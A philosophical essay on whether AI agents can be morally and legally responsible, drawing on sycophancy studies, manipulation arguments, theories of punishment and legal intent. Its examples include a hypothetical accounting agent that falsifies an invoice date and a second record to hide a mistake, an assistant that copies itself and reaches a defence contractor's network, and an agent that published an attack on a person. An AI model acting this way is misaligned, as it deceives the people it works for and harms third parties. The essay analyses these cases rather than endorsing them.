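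In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on 1,000 cases without human judges. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, and asked again after adding irrelevant details, an emotional story or another person's chat history. A separate program scored how similar in meaning the two lists were, out of a maximum of 1. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Their lists for pairs of unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, so the models found much the same features despite the distractions.

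A list can be wrong even if the model gives it twice. The researchers warn that a model could score well by giving vague answers that fit any case, although the comparison with unrelated cases should help expose this. They also warn that analysing written cases well does not show that a model would act well. *Position* (2026) adds that nobody has a general method for deciding which features of a new situation are morally relevant, so tests can only cover the features their designers thought of.

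Several other studies find less stable judgements. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked models who was at fault in everyday disputes. Superficial rewording changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as one would expect from asking the same question twice. Telling the same story from another point of view changed 24.3%. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because there is some reason to be suspicious when people describe their own quarrels.

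Changing a verdict because of an unrelated story is harder to defend. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional stories, for example about a bad smell, before simple moral choices such as whether to help a hit-and-run victim. The unpleasant stories made one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, over 30% less likely on average to choose the right action in clear cases. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, showed no significant effect in most of the tests.

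Shaw and colleagues point out that people seem to have similar weaknesses. In one experiment, people were more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls. But *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that emotion systematically shifted the moral judgments of seven models but not those of human participants, so the resemblance may be limited.

Models can also argue from several incompatible moral viewpoints. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a reason not to infer moral competence from sensible answers alone. A debating champion can argue for either side too, but we can usually find out which side she would choose herself. The side a model takes may depend on the text it has just processed.

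### Giving way when nobody has given a reason

Someone who responds to reasons should change her mind when she hears a good argument, and not merely because someone sounds sure. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, separate these by adding a remark to a question that expresses the user's opinion but contains no new information. For disputes like those in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, they compared how often a model blamed the person telling the story when the user suggested that this person was at fault, and when the user suggested the opposite:

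S = log₁₀ (share blamed after the first remark / share blamed after the second).

A score of 0 means the remark made no difference. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which corresponds to blaming the storyteller about 3.3 times as often when the user suggested it (10⁰·⁵²). Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times as often.

Bhalla and Gligorić then tried to reduce the effect on a set of debate questions. Telling the models not to be sycophantic (not to defer to the user's opinion) was unreliable and made some models worse. Giving them ten worked examples, in which a model considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, brought the score close to zero for most models. Exemptions depend on what an agent is able to do. With these examples, the models could often ignore the remark, so their failures do not prove that they lack the capacity.

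Even a simple question can make a model abandon correct answers. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), researchers replied "Are you sure?" to 200 answers from each model. GPT-5.2 went from 133 correct answers to 67, because it abandoned 72 correct answers and corrected only 6 wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 to 132. The two models' initial accuracy was almost equal, so it did not predict this difference.

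Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine older models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving any argument for it. They then measured how often each model switched to the answer that a standard test counts as correct, and how often it abandoned that answer:

| Type of question | Switched to the correct answer | Abandoned the correct answer |
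|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell good pressure from bad on moral questions. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the table. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the test's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. If their answers had nothing to do with the test's answers, we would expect them to switch equally often in both directions, even if they could tell good pressure from bad. The differences between models may be more informative. On moral questions, GPT-4o abandoned 13.1% of its correct answers and GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2%.

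Giving way to an argument is less clearly a fault, even if the argument is bad. *Who Flips?* (2026) found large differences in how often seven frontier models dropped correct answers after reading counterarguments. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), models answered 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7 and then read an argument for a different position. They moved 30 to 50% of the way towards positions no more than two points from their own, but only 7 to 24% of the way towards positions at least four points away. People also tend to accept views close to their own and resist distant ones. In another of the experiments, the more capable models resisted a majority but gave way when the other participants were unanimous.

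These results should not count too heavily against AI agents, because similar results in humans have not led us to conclude that people are unfit for blame. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line roughly a third of the time when everyone else in the room had given it.

### Which human case is closest?

Current AI agents seem most like the older children whose responsibility the common law decided case by case. Like those children, they know many moral rules but apply them unevenly and sometimes give them up because somebody insists. The comparison fits some models much better than others, and AI agents can discuss morality far better than a child can.

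The psychopath is the next best comparison, because an AI agent may explain why an act is wrong without caring about it. But the comparison assumes that nothing matters to the agent, which tests of moral reasoning cannot settle. These models also typically fail by going along with other people's wishes too often, whereas a psychopath tends to ignore them.

Most of this evidence comes from written answers to short questions. An agent that stands by its verdict in a conversation may still ignore it during a long task. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, uses conditions from Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on groups. A responsible agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. Dai argues that a system might represent complex moral judgements and still lack control over the harm in question. This is true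 of a model that only gives advice, but it is less convincing for MJ Rathbun, which could have written its attack on Scott Shambaugh without publishing it.

### The argument from design

Suppose an AI agent did have mature control and a good grasp of moral reasons. Someone could still argue that it is not responsible because other people made it that way. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers determine what an AI agent values and how it weighs reasons.
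2. They do this without consulting the agent's own judgement, because it has none until they have given it one.
3. The agent's acts result from these values and from circumstances that it did not choose.
4. Nobody is responsible for acts that result from values given to them in this way.
5. AI agents are therefore not responsible for what they do.

In 2019, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued that even a robot with every capacity that responsibility requires would lack autonomy because of its history. They relied on Mele's view that people are not autonomous if someone gave them their values by bypassing their ability to assess those values. In one of Mele's examples, a dean wishes that Beth, who is relaxed about work, were like her colleague Ann, a philosopher who works all the time. The dean has Beth brainwashed overnight, and she wakes up with Ann's values. Mele thinks that only Ann, who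 developed her values over many years, is autonomous.

A newly trained model had no earlier values for anyone to override, so in this respect it is more like an infant than like Beth. Beth is a better comparison for a model whose settled habits a company replaces by retraining it.

Derk Pereboom tried to show that ordinary people are in the same position as someone whom others have manipulated. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), he describes four versions of a story in which Professor Plum murders White for selfish reasons:

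1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment, and make it selfish.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly most of the time.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason like this before he was old enough to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing, but the distant past and the laws of nature determine everything he does.

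In all four versions, Plum thinks about what to do, approves of his own desires and can respond to reasons, including moral ones. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists control him. He then argues that no difference between one version and the next is important enough to make Plum responsible, so Plum is not responsible in the ordinary version either.

An AI agent is most like the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at the beginning of his life. Pereboom concludes that if everything people do has causes beyond their control, nobody deserves blame in the most basic sense, although society may still protect itself against dangerous people. Someone who wants to excuse AI agents but still blame humans has to find an important difference between being programmed and growing up normally. Michael McKenna argues in the opposite direction, starting from the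 ordinary Plum, who seems responsible, and concluding that the manipulated Plum may be responsible too.

In Mele's zygote example, published in 2006, nobody interferes with the agent after his life begins. The goddess Diana knows everything about a deterministic universe. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a fertilised egg that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring it about. Ernie grows up to be thoughtful and self-controlled, and he performs the act because he judges it best. If Diana's plan means that Ernie is not responsible, it is hard to see how an ordinary man with the same life could be. Mele doesn't claim that this settles the matter.

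AI developers have much less foresight than Diana. They choose the training data and what to reward, but they often discover the resulting values only by testing the model. GPT-4o's unequal valuation of American and Japanese lives is probably an example. Developers therefore determine what an agent values only in the sense that they cause it to have its values, without selecting each one.

### What the replies cost

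One reply is that upbringing shapes humans too. People do not choose their parents or their first language, and many keep the religion they grew up with. Pereboom agrees, but takes this as a reason to blame neither humans nor machines. We could answer that children are still responsible because their parents never fully control how they turn out. This would also support holding AI agents responsible, since their developers do not fully control them. But it implies that the better developers become at giving agents good values, the less credit the agents deserve for acting on them. Wolf would reject this implication, because she holds that someone who reliably acts for good reasons deserves credit even if they could not have acted otherwise.

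Another reply is that only present capacities matter. Frankfurt thought that if people identify with their desires, it doesn't matter how they came to have them. Dennett's claim that a copied machine with an invented past would have the same moral standing as the original depends on a similar idea. This reply fits how people usually blame one another, since they rarely investigate a wrongdoer's childhood first. Its drawback is that Beth would be as responsible as Ann on the morning after the brainwashing. Similarly, if an operator rewrote an agent's values a second before it acted, the agent would be as responsible as one that had held those values for years, provided it met all the other conditions. Fischer and Ravizza could not accept this reply, because they require agents to have come to see themselves as responsible, which is partly a matter of history.

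The agent and its designer may also both be responsible, since blaming one person need not reduce another's blame. If two people rob a bank together, each may be fully to blame. Perhaps Ernie is to blame too, and we hesitate to say so only because Diana's part in the act is so striking. This would explain why we might wrongly excuse him, but it does not show that he is to blame, so the agent would still have to meet the other conditions for responsibility.

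Sharing responsibility also creates a practical risk that developers will use their agents as scapegoats, and Kneer and Stuart's fertiliser experiment suggests that this might work. Dai would avoid this by treating an AI system's behaviour as the outcome of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims decided what to build. Suppose a company trains an agent to please its users, and a user then talks it into deleting Maria's data. On Dai's approach, we would ask who decided that pleasing users should count for so much. Even if the agent deserves some blame for giving way, the company could hardly use that weakness as an excuse, since the company's own training produced it.

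## Blame and punishment: feeling, vulnerability and a lasting bearer

Suppose Maria's company decides that its AI agent deserves some blame for deleting her data. It could send the agent a reprimand, take away its permissions or ask the developer to retrain the model. Someone might object that these are only ways of managing software, and that nobody can really blame something that feels nothing and can be restored from a backup. Under the sixth premise, a responsible agent must be fit for blame and sanction, so if this objection is right, the AI agent cannot be responsible.

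### Resentment and the objective attitude

Most recent philosophy of blame starts from P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), in which he pointed out how much people care about the attitudes behind what others do to them. If someone accidentally treads on a man's hand while trying to help him, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but he will resent the contempt in a way he would not resent the accident.

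Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another "reactive attitudes". These attitudes rest on a demand for a reasonable degree of good will. People feel indignation at those who ignore this demand when it is made on behalf of others, and guilt when they fail to meet it themselves.

Wallace's distinction between excuses and exemptions originates here. People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards someone who is exempt, such as a small child. They see that person as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. We can pity or fear someone we see this way, and even love them in some ways, but we cannot resent them. We can talk and negotiate with them, but Strawson thought we could only pretend to reason with them.

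People sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults too, for instance to get relief from a difficult relationship. Strawson thought that nobody could keep this up towards everyone, because human beings are too deeply committed to relationships with one another. He concluded that no philosophical theory about whether our acts have prior causes could make us give up resentment and gratitude. If we could choose, he thought, we would have to weigh the gains and losses to human life. McGeer (2014) therefore finds a consequentialist strand in Strawson's defence of responsibility, alongside his appeals to human nature and everyday practice.

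### Does resentment fit an AI agent?

MJ Rathbun's post about Scott Shambaugh looked like ill will, and if a human had written it, few people would have thought resentment inappropriate. Gary Watson argued in 1987 that resentment is also an early form of communication. When we resent wrongdoers, we address a demand to them, so resentment makes sense only if they can understand that demand. Unlike an infant, an AI agent can at least take in such a demand and reply to it.

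Rathbun replied with an apology. For Strawson, asking for forgiveness means admitting that one's attitude deserved resentment and renouncing that attitude for the future. A language model can easily write both the admission and the renunciation. But to really renounce an attitude, an agent would need some way to carry the change into later sessions, perhaps by editing its personality file, and we could check whether it had done so.

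*Strawson's take on responsibility applied to AI* (Cromzigt, 2016) suggests that AI systems could be responsible if people accepted them as members of the moral community. Cromzigt thinks acceptance depends on whether people see a system as able to learn from praise and blame. A problem with this test is that people blame things readily, including, as she mentions, their cars and even the weather, though usually only for a moment. People's resentment of a thing therefore doesn't show whether resentment is appropriate.

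Strawson's reason for keeping the reactive attitudes also does not extend easily to machines. He thought that someone who took the objective attitude towards every human being would be very isolated. A software maintainer who blocks troublesome agents without resenting them loses very little. This might change if people worked beside the same agent for years and came to rely on its good will, but at present we can choose how to regard these agents. One reason not to resent them is that resentment may distract us from the people who run them.

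### The argument from consciousness

Many philosophers think that blame cannot fit a machine because the machine feels nothing. Their main arguments fit together like this:

1. A responsible agent must be a fit target of blame and punishment.
2. Only a being that can feel is a fit target of blame and punishment.
3. A responsible agent must understand why wrongs matter.
4. Only a being that has felt pleasure or pain can understand this.
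5. AI agents feel nothing.
6. AI agents are therefore not responsible.

The points about punishment and about understanding are independent, so a critic who accepts that AI agents feel nothing has to answer both.

Himma supports the claim about punishment in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*. He thinks that choosing freely and knowing right from wrong both require consciousness, and that it is irrational to praise or censure something that cannot have feelings like pride or shame, however well it computes. Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion in 2007 about weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and can punish it only if it can suffer.

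Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, supports the claim about understanding. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a human being but without experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends just as people do, but without sympathy or guilt. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and it moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks the values of a machine without feelings could only be items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each.

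### Can blame do without feeling?

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 for a "mind-less morality". They count a program as a moral agent if it can cause good or harm, interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state and can adapt its rules. As Véliz quotes them, an agent is accountable for an act if it is the source of it, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Véliz objects that if we identify something as a moral agent, we must also be able to evaluate it as responsible. The disagreement is partly about words. A hospital could use Floridi and Sanders' terms to call a program's conduct bad and correct it, but those terms would not help the hospital decide whether to blame the program.

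Companies are a better counterexample. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a suitably organised company can be responsible as an agent in its own right, and hardly anyone thinks that a company feels shame. But a company's members can feel shame, and Semler (2025) acknowledges in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that this weakens the analogy, although she thinks moral agency doesn't require consciousness.

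Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, thinks a company's members matter for a different reason. A company can set goals, judge options and recognise harms through its policies and voting procedures. An intelligent machine can do much the same, but its designers have fixed the beliefs and desires that guide its choices, which Courtenage compares to covert manipulation. A company avoids this problem because its members can still choose freely. He allows that a machine might avoid it too if its design left enough open.

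A fine on a company can make sense even after everyone who took part in the offence has left, so the one who did wrong need not be the one who feels the punishment. But the fine still affects the current staff, who have to find the money and avoid another fine. The claim that punishment could make sense even if nobody felt it goes further than this example.

Those who justify blame by what it achieves, as Schlick did, will take that step. Strawson agreed that blame is useful but thought its usefulness was the wrong sort of basis for it. H. L. A. Hart's 1959 definition of punishment falls somewhere between these views. It requires pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant, so a prisoner who likes prison is still being punished. The definition does not require suffering in every case, although it was plainly written for creatures that can suffer.

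Semler's own argument is mainly about understanding. She imagines building a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs except consciousness. The robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It could explain why an act was wrong and apply the explanation to new cases. People also understand harms they cannot imagine feeling. We know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, for instance, though we have no idea what its suffering is like.

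Véliz claims only that we need some experience of pleasure and pain, not that we need to have felt every kind of pain. Semler concedes that her own examples cannot refute this, because they involve people who have felt something. She replies that Véliz still has to explain what the feeling adds. If a zombie injures someone, explains correctly why this was wrong and offers compensation, Semler sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible. She admits that this will not convince those who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, including Strawson and Shoemaker.

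Semler's argument about understanding seems more convincing than Véliz's, at least until someone explains what the missing ingredient does. Some of Véliz's evidence is also out of date. She wrote that one can program an algorithm but not persuade it, which was true of the systems she had in mind, such as those that target vulnerable people as customers for low-quality colleges. But a language-model agent often changes its plan when someone gives it a reason. The argument about blame is harder to answer, because a being could understand a reprimand perfectly and still not mind it.

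Véliz puts the burden of proof on those who think machines can feel, since nobody can prove that even rocks feel nothing. This is a sensible way to decide whom to blame, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to punish AI agents. If an agent can suffer, it is a moral patient, and a developer who punishes it carelessly may be cruel. A developer who blames an agent on the assumption that it has feelings must also consider those feelings when deciding how to treat it.

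### What punishment is for

Véliz calls the punishment of robots "mere staging", and locking one in a cell would be strange. Whether other sanctions would be equally empty depends on what they are meant to achieve.

Deterrence requires an agent that can foresee a sanction, has goals that the sanction would set back, and takes this into account before it acts. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AI agents can meet these requirements without being conscious. Suppose an agent would gain 10 units of progress towards its goal by breaking the law. If it has a 25% chance of being caught and would then lose 60 units, its expected loss is 0.25 × 60 = 15, which is more than it would gain, so it should obey. But the sanction has to fall on the agent that broke the law. If investigators cannot tell that agent apart from four others and pick one of the five at random, its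 expected loss drops to 3, and it gains more by breaking the law than it expects to lose.

Current models may not respond to incentives this neatly. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when a good entry would fund an outcome they had ranked highly. Models do respond to threats in their instructions, but their response may depend little on whether anyone carries the threats out. An agent whose session has ended learns nothing from its punishment unless a record of it is available in a later session.

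Retribution requires a wrongdoer who deserves to lose something. In the most familiar version, the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, which rules out anything that cannot suffer. In the version Herbert Morris proposed in 1968, an offender has taken an unfair advantage over people who restrained themselves, and punishment removes that advantage. A trading agent that profited from fraud could lose its profits without feeling anything. It would still have to deserve the loss, so the other premises would have to be true of it.

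Some philosophers think that punishment should communicate something to the offender. According to R. A. Duff, it should try to get offenders to see what they did wrong, while respecting their freedom to remain unpersuaded. An AI agent could read a reprimand, dispute it and record what it accepted in its memory files. Retraining is more like giving someone a pill to remove their anger than arguing against it, because it changes the model's weights whether or not the agent has accepted any reason to change.

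Incapacitation only requires that the target be dangerous and that someone be able to stop it, so it works on dangerous dogs as well as on people. Software is often easier to incapacitate, since an operator can revoke a password in seconds. However, if the developer has published the model's weights, other people may have copies that nobody can recall.

Reform requires an offender that can improve. Developers can often change a model's behaviour more thoroughly than a prison can change a prisoner's, but a reformed thief is supposed to be the same person with better values. If retraining replaces most of what led to the offence, it is unclear whether the developer has reformed the offender or replaced it. The retrained model may also behave well only in situations that resemble its training.

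A developer who wants to sanction a model can retrain it, restrict what it can do or delete it. These measures serve the aims of punishment to very different degrees:

| Aim | Retraining | Restricting | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | If the agent foresees it and wants to keep its goals | If the agent needs the access for its goals | If its goals extend beyond its deletion |
| Retribution | Hardly, since it aims at improvement | If the agent deserves the loss and the loss matters to it | On the same conditions |
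| Moral communication | No | Only with reasons that the agent can consider | No, since nothing is left to respond |
| Incapacitation | If the new behaviour is reliable | Yes | If no copies remain |
| Reform | Yes, if changing behaviour is enough | Perhaps, as part of a trial period | No |

Floridi and Sanders suggested similar sanctions for programs in 2004, including modifying them, cutting them off from the network and deleting them without a backup. Manufacturers do much the same to products with no moral standing, as when they repair or recall a car. Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses condemnation. By this standard, deleting a model to condemn what it did might be punishment, if one can sensibly condemn a model, but deleting it to save storage space is not.

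### Backups and promises

Dennett came to think that the ease of copying software was an obstacle to responsibility. In a 2019 essay, he argued that robots, like Superman, are too invulnerable to make a credible promise. People can rely on each other's promises partly because someone who breaks one risks losing friends, freedom or a good name. If a court locks up or dismantles a robot, its owner can load last night's backup into another body, so the robot loses at most a day.

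In 2019 he was asking what a machine with the right capacities would stand to lose. His earlier view that a copied mind would have the same moral standing as the original was about whether a machine needs a real childhood to have those capacities, so the two positions need not conflict.

The argument is good against the idea that we could punish an agent by destroying one copy of it, but it is less convincing about promises in general. A dying woman can credibly promise to keep a friend's secret, although nobody will be able to punish her for telling it. Her friend trusts her character. People might trust an agent on similar grounds if it had kept thousands of promises and its operator could not quietly change its values, though operators usually can.

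An agent's goals can be vulnerable even if its memory is backed up. If an agent has to deliver a report by Friday and someone suspends it until Monday, it will miss the deadline even if its files are restored. An agent could also deposit money with a third party, as builders sometimes do, and forfeit it if it breaks its word.

Engineers could make agents more vulnerable by tying each one to a single machine and forbidding backups. This would give the agents more to lose, but it would also deprive their owners of a useful safeguard against ordinary faults. If the agents turned out to have feelings, the engineers would also have made them mortal so that they could be punished.

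### Responsibility gaps

If AI agents are not fit for blame, there may sometimes be no one who is. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and it would then be unfair to blame them.

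In 2016 John Danaher described a related problem he called a retribution gap. People who suffer serious harm tend to want a culprit, and experiments suggest many want to punish machines. If the machine cannot deserve punishment and no human does, this wish has no suitable target. Danaher worried that people would punish scapegoats, such as a junior employee who happened to be supervising the system. He also saw an opportunity for those who think societies should give up retribution.

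Gaps of this kind may be rarer than they look. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes between cases where it is hard to find out who is responsible and cases where there is no one to hold to account. Large organisations produced cases of the first kind long before AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that it can be hard to link a harm directly to one person when people act together and through technology. Rathbun had an operator all along, although Shambaugh could not identify them at first.

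Blame also does not require anyone to have foreseen exactly what would happen. If the owner of a savage dog leaves the gate open and it bites someone, the owner is to blame even without knowing whom it would bite. Rathbun's operator seems to be in a similar position. Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that technology creates responsibility gaps at all, partly because responsibility takes several forms. If nobody is accountable for a decision, for example, someone may still be answerable for having let a machine make it.

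Tigard's denial seems too strong. Suppose a hospital tests an agent carefully, supervises it well and uses it because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff did. The agent then harms a patient in a way nobody had reason to expect. Several people may owe the patient an explanation and the hospital may owe compensation, but it is hard to see whom the patient could rightly resent. We accept that nobody is to blame for some deaths in surgery, and perhaps we should accept it here. Such a gap would not be evidence that the agent is to blame, because needing someone to blame does not give a machine the capacities that blame requires.

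### What would bear the blame?

Someone who thinks AI agents can deserve blame still has to say which thing deserves it. A human wrongdoer has one body and one continuous life, so we blame the person. With an AI agent there are at least four candidates: the model's weights, the copy that was running at the time, the character it presents, and the whole system of model, instructions, memory and tools.

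In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers takes up the closely related question of what a user is talking to. He favours something like a thread, which exists as long as the conversation continues and carries its history along. The weights are hard to defend as the answer, because one set of weights takes part in a huge number of conversations at once and may appear to believe contradictory things in different ones. A piece of hardware is also hard to defend, since a data centre may handle successive messages in one conversation on different machines. Chalmers credits threads with "quasi-beliefs", which they have if their behaviour fits the belief, and leaves open whether these are real beliefs.

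If Chalmers is right, a user who opens a new conversation to complain about yesterday's advice is addressing something that did not give it. If an agent keeps memory files, we might count all the sessions those files connect as one long thread.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, divides the responsibility instead. He starts from the premise that no one can make promises on behalf of anyone else, so whoever receives something is responsible for what they do with it. The model only returns text, and the program around it accepts that text and acts on it. Burgess therefore holds the program responsible for the act and its owner ultimately responsible. This helps trace what happened, but he describes the program as though it chose whether to follow the model. In many agents, the program runs whatever command the model produces. By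 Burgess's own rule, a component that makes no decisions of its own is fully determined by its user, so the program's share of the responsibility would pass to the owner.

### One wrong among a thousand copies

Suppose a firm runs a thousand copies of one model, each doing the accounts for a different shop. The copies start with the same weights and instructions, but each keeps its own memory files. The copy that works for a bakery misses a payment to a flour supplier, then changes the date on the invoice to hide the mistake.

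If we blame the weights, we blame something the other 999 copies share. Those copies have done nothing wrong, but they may well have the same tendency. The firm can find out by giving each one a forgotten bill and the chance to hide the mistake. If 900 of them change the date, the fault lies mostly in the model, and the firm should retrain it for everyone's sake.

The other extreme is harder to judge. Suppose each copy has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the date in that situation. If all thousand face it once, the chance that at least one changes the date is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The bakery's copy may then differ from the rest only in its bad luck. Human wrongdoers are sometimes unlucky in a similar way. Plenty of people who were never offered a bribe would have taken one, and we still blame only those who took one. But we don't usually know that a thousand other people have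 exactly the same character as the person we are blaming.

If we blame the running copy, meaning the one session in which it changed the date, that copy may no longer exist by the time the supplier complains. We could instead blame the character, perhaps a cheerful assistant called Poppy whom the bakery knows as its accountant. But the firm could give the same name and manner to a different model tomorrow, or to all thousand copies today.

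The whole system is probably the best candidate for a lasting bearer of blame. It contains the memory of the act and the access to the accounts, so people can question it, correct the record with it and restrict what it does next. This choice also fits List's view that agency belongs to the whole system. But the system's continuity depends on other people's choices. If the firm replaces the model and keeps the memory files, the new model will read that it changed the date, much as a new manager reads about an old scandal. Deleting the files and keeping the model would remove the record but leave the tendency to act the same way.

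The firm could also copy the bakery's files to ten new shops, and ten agents would then remember the offence. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that if a person divided in two, what matters in survival could continue in both resulting people, even though they could not both be identical with the original. On a view like his, all ten agents may inherit some of the blame, but that does not mean each should suffer the full penalty. The supplier needs the money only once, though all ten agents may need watching.

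The right target therefore depends partly on the purpose. The firm has to examine the weights to prevent a repeat, and the memory and permissions to find out what happened at the bakery. People rarely have to separate these questions for a human offender, because the person who remembers the act is also the person who might repeat it.

### A company for every AI agent

Arbel and his colleagues think someone will have to create lasting bearers of responsibility for AI agents' acts. They imagine a man in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults models from other companies and sends out cheaper agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection.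 It is also unclear whether the story contains one AI agent, eighteen or some other number.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying an agent. Thin identity connects each act with a human in charge. Thick identity picks out the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals. They think thin identity is necessary but will not be enough, because owners cannot watch everything their agents do, and agents sometimes pursue goals no human gave them.

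Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official acts would have to carry a digital certificate unique to that A-corp. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents. Anyone could then trace an act through the A-corp to its owner.

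Thick identity is supposed to develop gradually. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and an A-corp's managers would hold these resources through the A-corp. A manager would therefore have good reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable goals and to take care to avoid harm, because paying damages would reduce their resources.

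In the bakery's case, the A-corp would owe the supplier for the late payment whichever model did the accounts, even if that model were later replaced. An A-corp would also partly answer Dennett's objection, because a backup can restore an agent's files but not the money it has paid in damages. Neither point depends on whether the agent feels anything or deserves blame, and Arbel and colleagues describe their reasons as purely pragmatic.

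The prediction about thick identity is the weakest part of the proposal, because it describes how a market that does not yet exist would settle. Managers would have to judge whether other agents share their goals, which human developers still cannot do reliably. Badly run A-corps might also harm many people before they ran out of money. And an agent might bankrupt its A-corp to achieve one result that it cared about more than anything it could do afterwards.

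## Legal responsibility and membership of society

Suppose the flour supplier sues over the invoice whose date the bakery's accounting agent changed. The court has to decide whether somebody owes the supplier money, and it can do so without deciding whether the agent has purposes, is aware of itself or deserves blame. It may treat the false date as a deliberate deception by the bakery, or by the firm that runs the agent, even if no human at either business knew about it.

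### Intent without a mind

Courts already attribute intent to people and organisations without finding that anyone had a matching thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because a reasonable person would have taken his words and conduct seriously. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld a railway company's conviction for illegal rebates that its staff had arranged, although a company has no mind apart from theirs. Most American states also recognise contracts made by "electronic agents", which are programs that can agree to terms without human review.

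*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) concludes from cases like these that intent in law is a tool and not a report on mental states. It helps courts decide which promises bind, how much blame to assign and who should have taken extra care. This is convincing for contracts and companies but less so for crimes. Gervais and Nay point out that criminal courts usually infer intent from conduct, but conduct can be evidence of a mental state that matters in itself, as swelling is evidence of a broken bone. They accept that criminal law is the hardest area for their view, and they oppose punishing AI systems.

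Legislators could go further and make AI agents themselves liable. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, argues that nothing prevents this, because humans create law and it need not match any prior facts about who is "really" an agent. She adds that there is no real agency for the law to match. One can accept the first claim without the second. Whether legislators should make AI agents liable is a separate question.

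Gervais and Nay separate three layers of the problem. In the invoice example, status concerns whether the agent is a legal person that the supplier could sue. Attribution concerns whether the false date counts as a deception and, if so, whose. Governance concerns arrangements such as insurance, record-keeping and compensation funds. A court can settle attribution without giving the agent any legal status.

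Gervais and Nay argue that treating an AI system's conduct as intentional does not make the system a person under another name. In their account, the law attributes intention one area at a time, so conduct that counts as intentional in a claim for damages need not count as intentional in a criminal trial. A human or a company also remains responsible, and the AI system gains no right to own property, make contracts or sue.

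### Five factors and one false invoice

Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors when deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. A court might apply them to a case in which the supplier queried the late payment and the bakery's agent then altered a second record to match the false date.

| Factor | What a court would ask | The bakery's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Did the system choose its own means? | Nobody told it to change the date |
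| Goal persistence | Did it adapt to obstacles and keep the same aim? | It altered a second record after the query |
| Inducement of reliance | Did its designers build it so that people would trust it? | It wrote to the supplier as the bakery's accountant |
| Opacity | Can anyone reconstruct why it acted? | The firm has its messages but cannot explain the choice |
| Deployment context | Is this a high-risk area, or are vulnerable people involved? | It handles money, and finance counts as high-risk |

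All five factors favour treating the false date as intentional in a claim for damages. The bakery would then be in much the same position as if a human bookkeeper had changed the date. It might in turn have a claim against the firm, which chose the model and its safeguards. The baker would still not be guilty of fraud, since she knew nothing about the change. The firm's managers would be in a worse position if they had seen other copies of the agent change dates and kept selling the service. Gervais and Nay think that consciously taking such a risk could amount to recklessness, and that deliberately refusing to test a system could count as knowing what the tests would have shown.

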